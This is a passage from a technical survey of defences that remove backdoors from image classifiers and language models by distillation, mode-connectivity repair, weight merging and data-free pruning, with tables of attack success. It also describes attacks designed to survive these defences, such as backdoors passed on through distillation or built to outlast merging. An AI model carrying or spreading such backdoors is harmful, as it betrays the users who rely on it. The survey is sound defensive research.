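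$$L = \alpha L_{\text{CE}} + \beta L_{\text{KD}} + \gamma \left\| h_S - h_T \right\|_2^2.$$

$L_{\text{KD}}$ is the divergence between the two models' class probabilities, and $h_S$ and $h_T$ are their final internal features. An extra layer in the teacher expands its features to the student's dimension.

On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, a rare-word trigger succeeded 93% to 100% of the time after ordinary LoRA training and 2% to 7% after W2SDefense. Accuracy stayed at about 96%. With a trigger based on sentence structure, the gain was small because the attack succeeded only 17% to 25% of the time after ordinary LoRA training. The same kind of trigger was harder to remove on AG's News, a set of news articles in four classes, where it still succeeded 38% of the time in Llama 3 and 47% in Vicuna.

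Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the loss, using a backdoor whose trigger is the sentence "I watched this 3D movie":

| Training | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and probabilities | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and features | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Basic distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's answers, does little to remove a backdoor. The backdoored student already gives good answers on clean text, so it has little to learn from a clean teacher's answers. Matching the teacher's internal features forces the student to reorganise its own, as a new final layer does in Feature Shift Tuning.

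A defender with enough clean data to train BERT could use BERT itself, but it would be about four points less accurate on this task than the repaired models, since Wu and colleagues report 92% accuracy for a clean BERT. They also tested W2SDefense themselves, with a backdoored BERT as the student, and got less favourable results. Attack success averaged 27.25% on SST-2 and 3.34% on AG's News across six attacks.

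### The backdoored model as a teacher to avoid

Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reverse the roles. The teacher is the backdoored model itself, and the student, which starts as a copy, learns to disagree with it on triggered inputs. The loss is

$$L = -\lambda_1 D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{CE}},$$

where the left term covers inputs that a detector has flagged and the right term covers clean, labelled ones. Without the left term, most of the backdoor stayed. Without the right term, the model became useless.

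The detector scores each input on two measures. One is the distance between the input's internal features and those of clean text, in the three layers that best separate the classes. The other is how much a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of clean inputs.

On SST-2, with four attacks and four models, DUP reduced attack success to 5.8% or less, and to 1.4% or less in the two largest models, which have about three billion weights each. The detector doesn't have to be very good. In BERT, it missed 44% of the inputs with a sentence-structure trigger, but attack success still fell to 5.5%. However, SST-2 has only two classes, so a student that moves away from the attacker's answer necessarily moves towards the right one. With more classes, it could move towards another wrong answer.

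DUP also needs triggered inputs, which most defenders with a downloaded model don't have. They would have to wait until an attacker used the backdoor and the detector caught it. BeDKD similarly needs poisoned examples, which it looks for in the training data. It then alternates between imitating the backdoored teacher on clean text and moving away from it on the poisoned examples. This reduced average attack success on SST-2 to 1.79% with 320 clean examples per class and 32 poisoned ones.

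### Attacks that survive distillation

Distillation on clean data can pass a backdoor to the student if the trigger is a pattern that already occurs in ordinary images. Many researchers have assumed that clean distillation removes backdoors because the student is never trained on the teacher's response to the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a naturally occurring pattern and changes only the labels of training images that already contain it. Clean images also contain this trigger, so the student can learn the teacher's response to it. Attack success stayed above 96% after clean distillation.

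The prompts used to distill a language model may themselves contain triggers. In *on-policy distillation*, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that this method can pass on a backdoor when 2% of the prompts carry the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), however, reports that Llama and Gemma models learned a backdoor almost as well from the poisoned data alone, whereas a smaller Qwen model needed the teacher.

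NAD has had mixed results outside ordinary image classifiers. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) adapted it to the image encoder of a vision-language model, where it reduced attack success only from 92.00% to 89.33% and lowered the score on clean questions by 3.28 points. It also failed against the backdoors in *BadBone* (2026), which sit in a general-purpose image model that users adapt to their own tasks. It worked in *BackWeak* (2025), where the attacker had hidden a faint trigger in a teacher that others would distil. Applying NAD to that teacher before distillation kept the backdoor from reaching the students. Even where NAD stops the original trigger, the backdoor may remain. Abad and colleagues found alternative triggers that worked 63% to 85% of the time on repaired CIFAR-10 networks.

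## Repair by connecting or averaging model weights

A defender with two or more trained networks of the same design can combine their weights instead of training one network to imitate another. Some methods look for a better network on a path between two others, and some average the weights of several. Both approaches have worked in tests where every network being combined had a backdoor.

### Paths between trained networks

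A network's weights, taken as one long list, are its coordinates in "weight space", which has about 11 million dimensions for a ResNet-18. Each position has a loss, which we can picture as a height. Training moves the network downhill until it settles in a low region, called a basin.

Two networks trained separately on the same data usually end up far apart in weight space, and networks on the straight line between them can perform much worse than either. One reason is that the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. Neuron 1 might therefore respond to wings in one network and wheels in the other, and averaging the two networks' weights would produce a neuron that detects neither well.

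A curve between two trained networks can often avoid regions of high loss. The networks have "mode connectivity" if a simple curve joins them and the loss on clean data stays low all along it. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) trained such curves between networks that had been trained with different batch sizes, optimisers, starting weights or data augmentation.

### Mode-connectivity repair

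Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used these curves to repair backdoored networks. They chose a quadratic Bezier curve,

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two networks at its ends. The bend $\theta$ is a third set of weights that pulls the curve towards itself. The defender trains only the bend, to minimise the average clean loss along the curve:

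$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,1)}\big[\, l(\phi_\theta(t)) \,\big].$$

Here $l$ is the loss on the clean set and $U(0,1)$ means that every $t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The procedure is:

1. Take two networks as endpoints and freeze their weights.
2. Draw a random $t$ and compute the weights at that point on the curve.
3. Measure the loss of the resulting network on a batch of clean images, and move $\theta$ one step in the direction that lowers it.
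4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 epochs.
5. Choose a value of $t$, usually near one end, and keep the network at that point.

At $t = 0.1$, the mixing weights are $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for the first network, $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ for the bend and $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for the second network. The repaired model is thus about four-fifths the original network. The second network contributes almost nothing directly and affects the result mainly through its influence on the bend. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), for example, initializes the bend at the average of the two endpoints, so the curve is initially a straight line.

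In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues trained both endpoint networks on the same data, with 10% BadNets poisoning, so both had the same backdoor. They used VGG, a convolutional network without shortcut connections, for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. The table gives results with 2,500 clean images, at $t = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 and $t = 0.2$ for SVHN.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Attack success | SVHN: clean accuracy | Attack success |
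|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path connection | 88% | 1.1% | 96% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 1.5% | 96% | 14% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88% | 43% | 96% | 80% |
| Training from scratch | 50% | 0.4% | 87% | 3% |
| Random noise added to the first network | 21% | 97% | 13% | 51% |

Before repair, both backdoors on each dataset worked at least 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, path connection and fine-tuning removed the backdoor about equally well, but path connection gave four points higher clean accuracy. Its repaired model was even slightly more accurate than the endpoints, which scored 85% and 87%. On SVHN, the two methods were equally accurate, but fine-tuning left much more of the backdoor in place. Away from the ends of the curve, the networks' error on triggered images followed their error on clean ones, so they also classified most triggered images correctly.

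The defender still has to choose $t$ without knowing the attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues report results at $t = 0.1$ or $0.2$ for three of their four network-dataset pairs, and at $t = 0.7$ for the fourth. In the CIFAR-10 test the choice hardly mattered, because most networks between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$ resisted the trigger.

Most defenders have only one suspect network, so Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean data and using it as the other endpoint. In their test, they trained the curve on 250 images and the backdoor had stopped working by $t = 0.25$, but they had used 2,000 images to fine-tune the copy. The fine-tuned copy itself no longer responded to the trigger, so the test doesn't show whether a path can help where fine-tuning has failed.

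### Noise, gradients and a prepared attacker

Zhao and colleagues tested whether random changes to a backdoored network's weights would be enough to repair it. They added noise to the weights to make 1,000 versions of the network, and almost none combined good accuracy with a low attack success rate. The averages in the table suggest that noise ruins accuracy on the ordinary task before it removes the backdoor. This fits Wu and Wang's finding that a perturbed backdoored network tends to predict the attacker's target class, since a network that predicted that class for nearly every input would have low clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

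The control rules out luck, but it does not closely match the repair. The noise typically changed each weight by as much as the whole gap between the two endpoints, whereas a straight path at $t = 0.1$ covers only a tenth of that gap. The noisy networks were also not trained on clean data afterwards. Smaller noise followed by fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues had suggested in 2018, would be a fairer comparison.

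To explain the repair, Zhao and colleagues looked at input gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel. If two networks have the same loss and the same input gradient at an image, they behave alike on small variations of it. The researchers compared networks on the path with those at the ends, using

$$m = \frac{|s-1|}{2},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so a smaller $m$ means more similar behaviour. Clean images gave consistently smaller values than triggered ones. Networks on the path therefore treat clean images much as the endpoints do but treat triggered images differently. This describes the repair more than it explains it, because any network that has lost the backdoor should respond differently to triggered images.

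The defence was also tested against an attacker who expects it. The attacker connects two backdoored networks with a curve, using poisoned data, and adjusts the endpoints as well as the bend until nearly every network on the curve has the backdoor. The attacker then publishes the two endpoints, and the defender trains a new curve between them on clean data.

The defence still worked, but over a smaller part of the curve, roughly from $t = 0.25$ to $t = 0.75$. At $t = 0.27$ with 2,500 clean images, clean accuracy was 90% and attack success was 3.8%. A defender who had chosen $t = 0.1$ based on the earlier tests might have kept a network with an active backdoor. Fine-tuning did almost as well against this attack, with 88% accuracy and 4.1% attack success, so the attacker's preparations had not made the backdoor especially hard to remove.

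### When both ends lie in the same basin

Later tests, including the comparison with Neural Attention Distillation, were much less favourable. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested mode-connectivity repair with 5% of the training data on 32 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate. Attack success stayed above 80% in 23 of them. Clean accuracy hardly changed, though it usually rose by about one percentage point on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

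Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the choice of endpoints. They plotted the loss around a network with an SSBA backdoor and found that the network and its slightly fine-tuned copy lay in the same basin. The loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole curve between them, so no point on it was free of the backdoor. This would also explain why Zhao and colleagues did so well with two separately trained networks, which probably lay in different basins even though they shared a backdoor. If so, the original method is least suitable for a defender who has only one network.

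Their remedy, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity or TSC, creates a distant second endpoint from the one network the defender has, by reordering its neurons. If the matrix $P_l$ reorders layer $l$, the layer's weights change as

$$W_l \rightarrow P_l W_l P_{l-1}^\top,$$

and the network's outputs stay exactly the same. TSC chooses the order that makes the copy's activations on clean images as different as possible from the original's, position by position:

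$$P_l' = \arg\max_{P} \sum_i \left\| a_{i,l} - P a_{i,l} \right\|^2,$$

where $a_{i,l}$ lists the activations of layer $l$ on image $i$. The repair then runs as follows:

1. Reorder a copy of the backdoored network in this way.
2. Train a curve between the original and the copy on the clean set, and take the network at $t = 0.4$.
3. Reorder that network's neurons again, this time to match the original as closely as possible.
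4. Train another curve between the original and the realigned network, and again take the point at $t = 0.4$.
5. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat the whole procedure, for three rounds in all.

Interpolating between the weights of the original network and its shuffled copy mixes unrelated neurons, which damages both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Training on clean images repairs only the ordinary task. The realignment in step 3 is meant to recover more of the lost accuracy.

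The table gives attack success with 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet100. "Path" stands for the original mode-connectivity repair.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: no repair | Path | TSC | ImageNet100: no repair | Path | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 99.6% | 99.0% | 10.5% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 6.4% |
| LF | 98.0% | 97.3% | 3.8% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 5.4% |
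| SSBA | 94.9% | 92.1% | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 4.9% |
| Clean-label patch | 98.3% | 99.9% | 2.4% | 33.0% | 76.8% | 0.6% |

TSC kept attack success below 13% in all 32 cases, but it reduced clean accuracy by up to five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet100. The original method more than doubled the success rate of the weak clean-label backdoor on ImageNet100.

Peng and colleagues also prove that reordering the neurons raises an upper limit on the loss along the curve. The proof establishes less than their experiments do, because a higher limit allows a higher loss on triggered images but does not guarantee one.

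Curve training can use the network's original training loss, so both methods also apply to image encoders trained without labels. On encoders trained with SimCLR, which learns by matching altered versions of the same picture, the original method worked for two of three follow-on tasks but left attack success at 34% to 66% on the third, recognizing house numbers. On CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, it left attack success above 96%. TSC reduced attack success to at most 1.5% on CLIP and about 10% on the SimCLR encoders.

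### Averaging several models

People who adapt a published language model to a task usually start from the same base weights and train briefly. Their models stay close together in weight space and keep their neurons in the same order, so simply averaging the weights still produces a working model. Engineers call this merging and use it to improve accuracy or combine skills.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed merging as a way to remove backdoors. The defender takes the suspect model, with weights $W_p$, and $n-1$ other models for the same task, and computes

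$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_p + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} W_k\right).$$

If $n$ models start from the same base weights $W_0$ and training changes model $k$ by $\Delta_k$, averaging their weights gives $W_0$ plus the average of the changes. Changes that help with the common task tend to be similar across models, so averaging mostly preserves them. A change found in only one model shrinks to $1/n$ of its size.

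The effect on a backdoor can be larger than that, because a trigger usually acts through several layers in turn. Take the small network

$$z = p + v\,\text{ReLU}(uq),$$

where $p$ is the resemblance to an airplane, $q$ marks the white square and 2 is the threshold for "airplane", as before. The backdoored version has $v = 2$ and $u = 3$, and clean versions have zero for both. For a frog with $p = 0.5$ and the white square:

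| Models averaged | $v$ | $u$ | Added by the trigger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| One backdoored, one clean | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| One backdoored, two clean | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Two with the same backdoor, one clean | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.17 |

Averaging the backdoored model with one clean model makes the backdoor fail on this frog picture, but only just, and it would still work on a picture slightly more like an airplane. With two clean models, it fails by a comfortable margin. If two of the three models share the backdoor, it still works.

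Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, to produce one clean model and five with different backdoors. They planted each backdoor using 20% poisoned data. The table gives each backdoor's success rate.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
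| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words linked to the label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |
| Average | 95.0% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 18.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. Averaging five backdoored models worked far better than averaging one with a clean model, because each backdoor then made up a fifth of the mixture instead of half. *BackFlush* (2026) lists the need for verified clean models as a drawback of merging, but these results show that a defender can do without them if the backdoors differ. (It is a fairer description of Fine-Mixing, an earlier method that mixes suspect weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes.)

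On AG's News, merging brought the average to 2.8%, against 2.1% for a clean model. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the merged model scored 26.5% and the clean one 15.4%, so part of the backdoors probably survived there. The clean model's scores are above zero because the altered text is harder to classify or hints at the wrong label.

Merging requires no clean dataset and no training, but the defender needs several models with the same architecture and task. The models can be trained on different data. Arora and colleagues merged the rare-word SST-2 model with clean models trained on film, restaurant and product reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. With the IMDB model alone, attack success was still 99.5%, but with all three it fell to 13.1%, and clean accuracy was about 91%. They also took eight sentiment models of unknown history from Hugging Face and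 merged each of the 28 possible pairs with a backdoored model. Attack success fell well below its original level.

Merging backdoored instruction-tuned language models with a single clean model worked well. In one backdoored model, a trigger produced a malicious string 98.5% of the time, and merging reduced this to 2.0%. The merged model scored between the clean and backdoored models on four general benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8, the merged model 55.5 and the backdoored model 50.0.

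Later work mostly agrees that merging weakens ordinary backdoors. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) averaged nine clean CLIP image models with one that had a BadNets backdoor and measured attack success of 0.2% to 0.3%, with no loss of accuracy. *RogueMerge* (2026) reports that the older backdoors it used for comparison always worked in the attacker's language model, but their success rates dropped to low levels, such as 0%, after merging. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) simulates many participants training language models together. Its attacker refuses all updates from the others because accepting them is known to dilute the backdoor.

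### Too few models, or the same backdoor twice

Merging only two models gives much weaker protection. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this with RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT, in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. On SST-2, a rare-word backdoor still succeeded 39.3% of the time after averaging with a clean model, and 56.3% after averaging with a model that had an inserted-sentence backdoor. Adding a third model, with a synonym backdoor, lowered the rate to 9.5%, compared with 4.1% for a clean model. On AG's News, the rare-word backdoor still succeeded 65.4% of the time after averaging with one clean model.

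A backdoored model can influence an average more than a clean one even when the two are weighted equally. When Arora and colleagues merged a BERT model trained on poisoned data for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three, attack success was still 67.3%. Longer training probably moved the backdoored model's weights further from the base model's, so even half of that change was large. Merging all six models reduced the problem. Across 200 random mixtures of training lengths, attack success varied but stayed far below that of the original backdoored models.

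Li and colleagues propose switching modules instead of averaging them, so that each module, such as one weight matrix in an attention layer, comes whole from one model. They reason that a backdoor depends on a chain of modules working together, so a pattern that rarely takes neighbouring modules from the same model should break the chain. A search finds such a pattern once for each architecture. The defender then builds several candidates by swapping the models' roles in the pattern, and picks one using 20 to 50 clean examples per class.

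Switching does not reliably reduce attack success more than averaging. When the rare-word model was paired with one clean model, switching reduced attack success to 12.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging. But for a sentence-structure backdoor on AG's News, also with one clean model, attack success was 48.0% after switching and 36.4% after averaging. With three models on SST-2, the two methods gave similar results.

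Averaging relies on the models having different backdoors, but they can easily share one. One attacker can publish several models under different names, or several honest developers can train on the same poisoned public dataset. Li and colleagues merged four models, two with one backdoor and two with another. They report that averaging protected only as well as a merge of fewer models, while switching held up better.

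One of their image tests may show the same weakness by accident. They averaged two CIFAR-10 models, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with a backdoor meant for physical objects. Each trigger still worked 39.5% of the time. Averaging the BadNets model with a WaNet model instead left the rates at 13.8% and 10.6%, close to a clean model's 10%. The first pair's rates also matched almost exactly under every merging method they tried, which suggests that the two backdoors responded to nearly the same trigger.

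A backdoor in the base model would be worse still, because averaging shrinks only the changes $\Delta_k$ in the formula above and keeps the base weights $W_0$ in full. If every available model descends from the same poisoned base, and fine-tuning hasn't removed the backdoor from any of them, merging cannot dilute it. Arora and colleagues neutralised a backdoor that an attacker had planted in the weights before fine-tuning, but their merge included models without it. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that attackers who expect merging can design backdoors to survive it. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) found that merging can spread such a backdoor to tasks the attacker did not target.

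## How much clean data a repair needs

Nearly every repair so far has relied on clean, correctly labelled examples from the same source as the training data. Someone who downloads a network may have no such examples, because developers often publish a model but keep its training data private. The cost of checking images by hand grows with the number of images, and labels cost money too, which is why *Rethinking the Necessity of Labels in Backdoor Removal* studies repair with unlabelled data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences of several kinds that assume access to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 verified images.

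### Results by size

Three of the methods described earlier have been tested with several amounts of clean data. Mode-connectivity repair searches a curve between two networks for a better one, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the network to match the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy, and Logit-Margin Repulsion lowers the score of the suspected target class.

| Method | Test conditions | Clean set | Attack success left | Clean accuracy |
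|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode-connectivity repair | BadNets, CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 images | 1.1% | 88% |
| Mode-connectivity repair | Same | 1,000 images | 0.8% | 83% |
| Mode-connectivity repair | Same | 500 images | 1.5% | 80% |
| Mode-connectivity repair | Same | 250 images | 3.3% | 77% |
| Mode-connectivity repair | Same | 50 images | 2.5% | 63% |
| NAD | Average of six attacks, small WideResNet | 20% of training data | Near zero | – |
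| NAD | Same | 5% | 7.22% | 2.66 points lower |
| NAD | Same | 1% | 35.93% | 4.69 points lower |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | Average of nine attacks, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 0.53% | 0.5 points lower |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | BadNets and an invisible trigger, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 images (0.02%) | About 0.5% | – |

Yang and colleagues claim that Logit-Margin Repulsion works with 0.1% of the data, or 50 CIFAR-10 images. They tested it on two attacks with as few as ten images, an average of one per class.

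In the mode-connectivity test, a smaller clean set lowered accuracy but hardly affected the removal of the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also connected pairs of networks that they had never poisoned. Near the middle of the curve, accuracy still fell by up to five points with 2,500 images and up to ten with 1,000, so much of the lost accuracy comes from training a curve on few images, not from removing a backdoor. On images of house numbers, though, cutting the clean set from 2,500 images to 50 raised attack success from 2.5% to 16% after mode-connectivity repair, and from 14% to 60% after plain fine-tuning.

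For NAD, the smaller set mainly made backdoor removal less effective, perhaps partly because the teacher trained for fewer steps. Li and colleagues fine-tune the teacher for ten epochs in batches of 64 images. If they kept that schedule at every size, the teacher took about 400 training steps with 5% of CIFAR-10 and only about 80 with 1%. A defender with few images could train for more epochs, but would risk overfitting.

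More data doesn't help every method. In the same tests, fine-pruning gained almost nothing from a clean set larger than 5%, and plain fine-tuning with 20% still left attack success about ten points higher than NAD did. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning lost accuracy when its clean set grew to 5,000 images.

### Why the table is not a ranking

The rows differ in too many ways to establish that Logit-Margin Repulsion needs the least data. Zhao and colleagues started from two separately trained networks. Li and colleagues tuned NAD's loss weight for each attack, and their networks averaged 83.5% clean accuracy before repair, compared with 95.6% for those of Yang and colleagues.

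Even "1%" is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues describe their clean set once as about 1% of the training set, which would be 500 images, and once as 1% of the test set, which would be 100. Where the images come from may matter as much as how many there are. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from the test set. A network usually has a higher loss on images it never trained on, so test images produce larger gradients and may change the network more than the same number of training images would.

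Results for NAD show how much such details matter. With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, it left average attack success at 23.15% in tests by Yang and colleagues, but at only about 4% in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022). The 4% is a little doubtful, because for three of the seven attacks the paper gives exactly the same accuracy and attack success for NAD as for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which looks like a copying error. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 36.21% with five times as much data. The choice of attacks, networks and settings can evidently outweigh a fivefold difference in data. A fair ranking would need every method to repair the same networks with every amount of clean data, with settings chosen on clean data alone.

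### Pruning with no data at all

Zheng and colleagues rank channels using only the network's weights. They start from the observation that a trigger is a small change to an image with a large effect on the output, so the channels that detect it should be unusually sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ measures this sensitivity. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

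holds for every pair of inputs. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, they use an upper bound:

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \sigma(W_k^{(l)}) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to the channel's output, $W_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's weights, and $W^{(i)}$ holds those of the whole layer $i$. The spectral norm $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. All channels in a layer share the same product, so the defender only has to compare the values of $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$, after folding any batch normalisation into the weights. The method prunes channel $k$ if

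$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)},$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values across the layer. Zheng and colleagues set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

The cut-off limits how much the method can prune, because at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of the values in a layer can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above their mean, whatever the weights are. The method can therefore prune at most a tenth of the channels for $u = 3$ and one in 26 for $u = 5$. This limit protects accuracy, but it also means the method can't fully remove a backdoor that occupies a larger share of a layer.

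In a network with a BadNets backdoor, the channels with high bounds were mostly those whose output the trigger changed most. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning high-bound channels cut average attack success from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut attack success from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy by 1.04 points. The repair took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

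Later tests were much less favourable. Lin and colleagues ran the method on 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and it succeeded on two. They counted a repair as successful if attack success fell below 20% and accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. On CIFAR-10, even the BadNets backdoor still had 77.5% attack success after the repair. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) applied the method to networks that classify German traffic signs. A Blended backdoor still had 85% attack success afterwards, and a WaNet network kept its backdoor while its clean accuracy fell to 1%.

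Chen and colleagues blame the size of these triggers. A Lipschitz constant measures the change in output per unit of change in the input, so a trigger that changes the image a lot can work through channels of ordinary sensitivity. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Zheng and colleagues removed Blended and WaNet backdoors from their own networks. The attacker's training recipe may also matter, as it does for fine-tuning.

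Choosing $u$ is also difficult. Values of 3 to 4 worked on most of the designs Zheng and colleagues tried, but the best value for a 16-layer VGG was about 9, which failed elsewhere. A defender with no clean images can't measure clean accuracy, so they wouldn't notice a collapse like the one in the WaNet network.

### Refilling the pruned neurons

Lin and colleagues also repair a network without data, but they find the suspect neurons by unlearning. TSBD, described earlier, unlearns clean images and ranks neurons by how much their weights change. Lin and colleagues found that random noise can replace the clean images. In the last convolutional layer of networks with BadNets and Blended backdoors, the neurons whose weights changed most when the network unlearned noise also tended to change most when it unlearned triggered images.

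Pruning these neurons removes the backdoor but badly damages accuracy, and without clean data the defender can't fine-tune to restore it. Their method, OTBR, therefore combines the pruned network with the original:

1. Generate images of random noise with random labels, and train a copy of the suspect network to increase its loss on them for 20 steps.
2. Add up how far each neuron's weights moved, and prune the neurons that moved most from the original network.
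3. Starting at the first pruned layer, fill the gaps with mixtures of the surviving neurons.
4. Average the result with the original network.

Step 3 uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move mass from one set of places to another. It solves

$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \alpha_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \beta_j,$$

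where $T_{ij}$ is the mass that surviving neuron $i$ sends to position $j$ in the original layer, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the weights of the two neurons. Each surviving neuron has the same mass $\alpha_i$. The mass $\beta_j$ that a position receives is proportional to how far its neuron moved in step 1.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and the method prunes the third because it carries the backdoor. The other two have a mass of 0.5 each. If the positions must receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the cheapest plan leaves 0.1 of neuron 1 and 0.2 of neuron 2 where they are, since that costs nothing. The remaining 0.4 and 0.3 go to the third position, which gets the weights

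$$\frac{0.4\,w_1 + 0.3\,w_2}{0.7} \approx 0.57\,w_1 + 0.43\,w_2.$$

Averaging this network equally with the original halves the contribution of $w_3$ and leaves neurons 1 and 2 unchanged. As with merged models, halving a backdoor's weights in several successive layers can weaken the backdoor by much more than half.

For an SSBA backdoor on CIFAR-10, pruning alone lowered attack success to 0.02% but also cut clean accuracy to 40.6%. Averaging the pruned and original networks without the transport step gave 89.8% clean accuracy and 40.6% attack success. With the transport step, clean accuracy was 85.3% and attack success was 9.5%.

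OTBR met the success criteria in all 16 combinations. On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.15% to 5.82% and clean accuracy from 92.31% to 88.62%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 99.21% to 0.82% and accuracy from 56.31% to 53.83%. The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is considerable, but this is the most consistent result so far for a repair without data. Lin and colleagues varied the settings on a BadNets network and found that the repair worked when they pruned 5% to 25% of the neurons, and when they gave the refilled network 40% to 80% of the weight in the average. These ranges give a defender who can't check the outcome some room for error.

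### Images from another source

A defender who can't get images from the original source may be able to collect similar ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with I-BAU, which searches for one harmful change that works on all images and then trains the network to resist it. For a network trained on German traffic signs, they used a different collection of traffic signs and labeled them with the backdoored network. They also tried images reconstructed from the network. The table gives averages over eight attacks.

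| Images used for the repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97% | 100% |
| Original training images, 20 per class | 97% | 5% |
| All images from the other collection | 63% | 32% |
| Reconstructed images, 20 per class | 93% | 7% |

The other collection did badly even though it contained real traffic signs. Its classes didn't match those of the network, so some classes received few images or none. The test doesn't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the images' different appearance, and a defender who labelled similar images correctly might do better. When Han and colleagues used verified clean images to detect poisoned training data, the spread of those images across classes mattered more than their number.

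Chen and colleagues reconstruct images by training a generator on a related image collection and searching for outputs that the backdoored network confidently assigns to a given class. Realistic images alone were not enough, because small changes could easily flip the network's answers on them, and I-BAU's search found those changes instead of the trigger. The method, FreD, therefore also favours images whose predictions stay stable when the pixels or the network's weights change slightly. In tests on traffic signs, a trigger detector found no triggers in the reconstructed images. FreD uses no images from the original source, but it still needs the related collection to train the generator.

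Reconstructed images can also supplement a very small clean set. With one real image per class and an Input-Aware backdoor on CIFAR-10, I-BAU left clean accuracy at 52% and attack success at 18%. Adding 20 reconstructed images per class raised clean accuracy to 85% and lowered attack success to 1%, slightly better than the results with 20 real images per class.

### Clean sets from suspect data

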